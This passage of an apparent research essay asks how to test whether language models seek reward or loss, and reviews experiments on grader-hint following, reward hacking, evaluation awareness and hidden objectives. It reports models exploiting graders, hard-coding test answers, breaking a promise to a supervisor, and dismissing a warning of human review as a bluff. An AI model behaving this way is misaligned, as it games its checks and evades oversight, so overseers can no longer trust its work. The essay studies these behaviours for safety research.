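A test with an unfamiliar grader would be more informative, because a narrow habit should not transfer to it. Suppose the coding model from the earlier example finds a description of a new grader that deducts a point for code fitted to the tests and adds one for any program that begins with a certain useless comment. The user has asked for correct code without unnecessary comments.

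| Model | First attempt under the new grader | If the grader starts penalizing the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the pretraining data | Usually honest code | No change |
| Has a habit of fitting code to tests | Test-fitted code | No change |
| Wants to do what the user asks | Honest code without the comment | No change |
| Reward-seeker | Adds the comment | Leaves it out |
| Schemer | Whatever it thinks will get it deployed | Changes only if that serves its aim |

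The experimenters should not train the model on the new grader before testing it, since even a few rounds could create a habit of adding the comment. They should also include a version in which the description applies to another system's grader. If the model still adds the comment, it is probably responding to the description and not to its own expected score.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up to OpenAI's work on o3, comes close to this design. The prompt tells the model which kind of number to output, while a separate field contains a hint that the grader rewards a different kind. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3, across several wordings of the instructions. It still did so when the researchers renamed the field, and when they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is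 notoriously hard to reason in. In the Brainfuck version, the model decoded the hint step by step and then followed it.

A habit of fitting code to tests can't explain this. The habit would have to be the much broader one of finding out what a grader rewards and then doing it. If the model applies that habit to new graders and changes its answer when its belief about the score changes, it is a reward-seeker by definition, however it acquired the habit.

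The model might also have thought that the user wanted it to follow the hint. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that training a model to return hard-coded test answers might teach it that developers want such answers, without making it care about reward. To address this possibility, the researchers told the model, with increasing emphasis, that following the hint would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. It also did so when they warned that humans would review its reasoning, and it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

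A commenter on the post took this as a sign that the model cares about reward in the current episode (one attempt at a task) and little else, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would hide such behavior. One of the researchers disagreed and thought it was impossible to tell what the model was really after. The model had not yet gone through safety training, so it had no reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving openly. It also often convinced itself that developers would not catch it or secretly wanted it to follow the hint. The researcher added that a schemer might come to rely on chasing reward if this had worked throughout its training.

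Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether learning to exploit graders makes a model care about what graders reward. They took models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests and changed their beliefs by training them on invented documents about the preferences of graders and users, a method covered in the next section. They then measured how far the models' coding style shifted toward what the models believed the grader preferred. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, which that training had affected less, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention the exploits the models had learned, so narrow habits are unlikely to explain the change.

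Reward hacking and reward-seeking therefore seem to be related, but neither proves the other. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen writes that current models often cheat to score well, for instance by hard-coding test answers, training on data reserved for testing and downplaying problems. He calls this pattern "somewhat incoherent", but thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Most of these results would fit a mixture of habits and real score-seeking, in proportions that vary with the task.

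### Base models before the later training

None of these experiments tested a base model on its own. Højmark and colleagues' early o3 checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning. Their gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 "base" models had too, since they use "base" for a released model before their own additional training. Reward-seeking rose over o3's training, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens it, but its starting level is unknown because there is no measurement from before that training.

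Running the same tests on the base model would establish that starting point. If the base model showed no sensitivity to what graders reward, the later training must have created the disposition. If it showed some, loss-seeking would be one possible explanation. Another is that its training data describes students who study their examiners and programmers who write code to pass tests, so it might predict that the author of a solution would do the same. A commenter on the online version of Højmark and colleagues' paper suggests that pretraining supplies concepts such as tests and evaluators, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them when they help a model score well. On that account, the base model would need only an understanding of graders, without any goal involving them.

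The incentives also differ. In the coding example, a model gains 0.36 points per program by taking the grader into account instead of copying the data, but in pretraining on fixed text it gains nothing by doing so. Evidence that models learn to seek a score when this earns them more points is therefore weak evidence that they learn to do so in pretraining.

The results weaken Wheaton's argument that a network is unlikely to seek a loss it never receives as input. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes represented a grader when the prompt did not mention one, so a network can evidently form a concept of a scoring process it never observes directly, at least when that concept is useful and the situation contains some clues.

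The first outputs a base model produces in reinforcement learning, before any reward has changed its weights, would not distinguish a data-modeler from an as-if seeker, which treats the prompt as a training document. In the example, both would write test-fitted code 10% of the time. Only a model that already counted the grader's score as its own loss would start at 100%. A rate somewhat above 10% would be hard to interpret if the prompt described the tests, since human programmers who know the tests also write code to fit them.

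## Evidence from a model's beliefs and internal states

The most direct test for loss-seeking is to change what a model believes about its scoring without changing its beliefs about the text. This should change a loss-seeker's outputs but not a data-modeler's.

The new belief has to change which report is best. Convincing a model that developers use the Brier score would change neither predictor's reports, because honest reporting is also best under that rule. Suppose instead that the model believes the training program multiplies the loss by $w_i$ whenever token $i$ comes next. The earlier formula for loss masking, with $w_i$ in place of $s_i$, then gives the best report: each estimate times its $w_i$, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. With estimates of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a multiplier of 3 on the second token only, a loss-seeker reports about (0.50, 0.43, 0.07), while a data-modeler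 still reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

This test could detect loss-seekers that most earlier tests miss. Myopic and consequence-blind loss-seekers would change their reports, and so would an as-if seeker, which considers what loss its output would get in training. But a loss-seeker that wants low cross-entropy against the next token, regardless of what number the program computes, has no reason to care about the multiplier.

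### Teaching a model a fact without showing it what to do

If experimenters stated the new scoring rule in the prompt, a base model would treat the statement as part of the document it is continuing. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may disbelieve an implausible claim or recognize it as a test. They instead use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts from a world where the claim is true. The prompt then doesn't mention the claim, so the model has to recall it.

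Base models can act on facts they learn this way. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) showed this with descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the test prompts named the chatbot but not its task. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the base GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded 17% of the time. When the model had to combine two documents, one naming the company behind a chatbot and another describing the chatbot's task, the best score was 9%.

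A data-modeler would do this too. If its training documents describe Pangolin as answering in German, it should predict that Pangolin will write in German.

The same explanation covers a second experiment, which looks more like reward-seeking. Berglund and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model by reinforcement learning to write movie reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more. Models previously trained on documents about Pangolin found the German bonus and reached an average reward of 9.16, while the others never found it and stayed at about 0.95. The documents only had to make German replies likely enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them; they did not have to give the model a desire for reward. Afterwards the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, which suggests a habit.

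### Documents about rewards

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) applied the method to pretrained models that had received no further training, so their experiment comes closer than most to testing base models. They wrote two sets of documents about Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one, Claude always exploits flaws in its reward, and in the other it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing product review from mixed specifications.

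| Model | Measure | Before | After "always exploits" documents | After "never exploits" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | Exploits the task | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest in the series | Reasons about maximizing reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Exploits the task | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasons about maximizing reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents changed two beliefs at once. The first set describes Claude as a model that exploits its reward, and exploitation as the most efficient way to earn reward. The second set reverses both claims. A reward-seeker that believed the documents would act in whichever way they say earns reward most efficiently, while a data-modeler would write what they say an AI writes. Both would shift in the direction that Hu and colleagues observed.

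Changing what a model expects of AI can be enough to change its behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion weights behaved notably worse when their pretraining data included more documents about misaligned AI, and that documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the harmful effect "self-fulfilling misalignment".

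*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers gave a model documents about the biases of reward models (the networks that score outputs in some reinforcement learning) and trained it to exploit those biases. Teams of investigators then tried to discover what the model was pursuing. According to Højmark and colleagues, models taught such beliefs later behaved in line with them. Because the researchers trained the model to exploit its grader, the experiment isn't evidence that pretraining creates such a motive. It is more useful for checking detection methods, since a test for reward-seeking should give a positive result on a model like this one.

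### Setting the grader against someone else

Højmark and colleagues dealt with part of the confound by keeping descriptions of AI behavior out of their documents. The documents described only what graders, users, OpenAI's leadership or European law preferred. For example, a document might say that a grader favors one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python.

In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required one style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted that style. Similarly, a model that wants to help users could infer that they share a grader's preference. To distinguish such a model from one that wants to please the grader, the researchers used two copies of the model. For one copy, the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative. For the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then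 measured how much more often the first copy uses $f$.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party in every case. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader, which they attribute to its weak training.

They then applied the method to honesty, using checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leadership that values honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were swapped. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Both checkpoints read the same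 documents, so the documents alone can't explain why the swap changed the late checkpoint's behavior so much more.

In a base model, however, even these documents could change a data-modeler's predictions. It may have learned that AI systems end up doing what their graders reward, and so predict different text from an AI with a different grader. The method also gives only weak evidence when nothing changes, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before it worked, and their models didn't always recall the new facts during tasks.

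### A control for base models

A better test would use text that no AI wrote and no grader could have influenced. Suppose a collection of nineteenth-century letters ends with "Yours truly" 70% of the time, "Yours sincerely" 20% and "Yours faithfully" 10%. Experimenters could fine-tune each copy of a base model on documents describing a different multiplier for the loss on "sincerely" in this collection. The multiplier could not have affected how the letters were written, so a data-modeler's estimate should not change.

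| What the documents describe | Loss-seeker's probability for "sincerely" | Data-modeler's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The loss counts triple when "sincerely" comes next | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| The loss counts one third when "sincerely" comes next | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| It counts triple, but only for another company's model | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training on documents that repeat "sincerely" might make any model more likely to write it, but this would affect the second and third rows equally. The last row tests whether the model applies the claim to itself. The documents should describe a multiplier on the loss rather than extra copies of some letters, because extra copies would change what a data-modeler predicts the training set contains.

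The claim must also be false for the model's past training. If developers had used the multiplier, gradient descent would have taught a data-modeler to give the adjusted report. The fine-tuning data should leave out the letters themselves, because ordinary loss on them would push the model back toward honest reports.

Two checks would make a negative result more informative. First, experimenters could ask the model to complete a sentence about how many of 100 such letters end with "Yours sincerely", to confirm that it still expects about 20, and ask separately about the multiplier. Second, they could train a model that the test should detect. They would describe a multiplier in documents for each of many other collections and actually apply it in training, so that the model learned to look up the rule and adjust. If the test failed to detect this model on a new collection, a negative result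 for an ordinary base model would mean little.

### A predictor's estimate of its own loss

Researchers could also look for loss-seeking inside the network. Finding an internal estimate of the loss, which a loss-seeker needs, would not be enough, because a data-modeler has one too.

*When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies predictors of events with two outcomes. A predictor that gives an event probability $p$ implies an expected loss, which for cross-entropy is the entropy of its output, $H(p)$. In the three-token example, the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.802 nats, which is also the expected loss of the honest report. Anyone who can read the output can calculate its entropy, whether or not the predictor uses it.

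A network might contain a better estimate of its loss than this, but that would reveal a flaw in its predictions. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The actual loss differs from the predictor's own estimate by

$$\ell(y,p) - H(p) = (y-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Anything that can predict the difference between a model's actual loss and its own estimate of that loss from the input can also predict the error $y - p$, and could have improved the prediction. The exception is $p = 0.5$, where the difference is always zero. Suppose a model gives many events a probability of 0.7, and an internal signal picks out a group of them that happen 90% of the time. The model's estimate of its loss on this group is 0.611 nats, but its average loss is 0.441. A researcher could use the signal to estimate the loss more accurately, but the model could also have used it to report 0.9, which would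 have cut its loss to 0.325.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that this connection holds in both directions. They define a loss estimator's advantage as how much smaller its mean squared error is than that of the predictor's own estimate. An advantage of $\alpha$ implies a calibration error of at least $\alpha/2$ on some weighted group of inputs. Conversely, a calibration error of $\beta$, weighted by the logarithmic factor above, allows an advantage of at least $\beta^2$. The proof assumes a bounded loss, though they note that it can cover cross-entropy with some restrictions on the probabilities. In tests on credit and bank-marketing data, separately trained loss estimators had almost no advantage when the predictor was well calibrated and a larger one when it was poorly calibrated.

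Training on fixed text should therefore push both kinds of predictor to use any extra information about their loss to improve their predictions. That leaves only the entropy of the output, which a data-modeler has as a by-product of prediction. If a probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's internal states) recovers the expected loss, this is almost no evidence of loss-seeking. If the probe predicts the loss better than the entropy does, the most likely explanation is that the predictor is poorly fitted.

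Evidence that the model uses its loss estimate to choose its output would be more telling. Researchers could change the internal loss estimate without changing the estimate of the text, then check whether the output changes. But a data-modeler's output might change too, because uncertainty is useful for predicting text. For example, an author who is unsure often writes "perhaps". A more specific sign would be an internal estimate of the loss for reports the model doesn't give. In the three-token example, a loss-seeker that compares candidates could use the overconfident report's expected loss of 0.972 nats, while a data-modeler would have no use for it. But a loss-seeker might not compare candidates one at a time, so it might lack these estimates too.

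### Does a base model know that it is in training?

A loss-seeker that reasons about its training must know something about that training. Berglund and colleagues call this knowledge "situational awareness" and divide it into three parts: the model knows how developers build and test models like it, it can recognize which of these stages it is in, and it knows that these facts apply to itself. They compare a model that lacks the third part to an actor with amnesia who reads about his own illness in a newspaper but doesn't look for his medicine because he doesn't realize the story is about him.

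An as-if seeker needs the first and third parts, because it has to know how training scores outputs and that its own outputs are among those scored. It doesn't need the second, because it acts as if it were in training everywhere. An actual-loss seeker also benefits from the second, because it cares whether a program is really computing a loss.

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining provides this knowledge. In the 2023 exchange described earlier, Pfau listed several ways this knowledge could improve next-token prediction. A model that understood how developers select data could better predict what the data contain. It might draw on its own structure to predict other AI systems and papers about them. It could also recognize its own outputs if they appeared in later training data.

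In a 2026 discussion of alignment pretraining, one participant did not expect situational awareness to arise by default during pretraining, even in models much more capable than current ones. Another agreed, arguing that a base model has no "privileged personality" and acquires one only in later training. On this view, a model might still reason about its pretraining afterwards, using what it had absorbed.

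The point about personality is a good reason to doubt that the *characters* in a base model's text know about its training. It is weaker evidence against loss-seeking, because the loss-seeker would be the predictor that produces all the characters, and it could adjust its probabilities without any character mentioning it. Pfau's list also has a gap, because most of the benefits come from knowing facts about models and developers, which a network can use to predict text without connecting them to its own outputs.

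Berglund and colleagues believed in 2023 that base models at the level of GPT-3 lacked the second and third parts. Later experiments suggest that models can gain some self-knowledge through fine-tuning. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even. Llama 70B then predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did after training on the same facts about Llama. Before this training, however, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and even afterwards they failed on more complex tasks. These were not base models, so the results don't show how much self-knowledge pretraining alone produces.

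### Signs of training and grading inside models

Probes can detect a related distinction in base models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took 16 pairs of short prompts, one indicating a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference between the two in a model's internal states. They used the resulting direction to separate ordinary chat messages from questions in a test of honesty. In all six models, the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also examined the base versions of the two Olmo 3 models, where the distinction was already present. Fine-tuning sharpened it and changed its direction somewhat.

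This is weak evidence that a base model knows anyone is scoring it. Test questions and chat messages are different kinds of text, and a data-modeler must distinguish them to continue each correctly. Being in an evaluation is also different from having a loss computed on the next token. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's output correlated only weakly with such signs, never above 0.19.

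A signal that doesn't depend on the text would be harder to explain this way. Some developers use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training but not in use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout or random noise to a model's internal states while it read one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. At suitable strengths, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more. The base version of Olmo 3.1 was above chance, and its later versions exceeded 95%.

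A network that recognized dropout could in principle use it to tell training from deployment, regardless of the prompt. For an actual-loss seeker, recognizing dropout during training would raise $\pi$, the probability that a program will score its output. But Fornasiere and colleagues note that these models were, according to their developers, trained without dropout or noise. The models therefore detected a disturbance, but nothing in the experiment indicates that they treated it as a sign of training. Many recent developers don't use dropout, which removes the signal.

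The closest evidence that a representation of scoring affects outputs comes from reinforcement learning. Anthropic studied a version of Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks whose graders were easy to exploit. Internal signs that the model was aware of a grader became more common over training. The researchers then weakened these signs by subtracting a direction calculated from prompts about graded training. The model's reward fell, and it became less likely to flag minor choices as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. The changes mainly affected the presentation of its solutions rather than their content.

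This experiment shows that the representation exists and that changing it changes the output. But the model might have learned to write in a certain style whenever a task looks like training, without considering how that style is rewarded. Weakening its awareness of being graded would remove such a habit too. To tell whether the model is following a habit or considering the reward, researchers would have to keep that awareness in place and change what the model believes the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with other models. Anthropic also found that making the prompts more like real use reduced the same habits while lowering grader awareness only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter.

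Probes of this kind may not measure what their names suggest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model built to study awareness that doesn't appear in a model's writing. Four, made from contrasting prompts, had median scores between 0.45 and 0.56 across four sets of tasks, close to chance. One scored 0.931 on a single set but did not generalize to the others. The best of the ten had a median of 0.661. A probe for "being in training" in a base model would need the same kind of check, on a model that experimenters had given known beliefs about its training.
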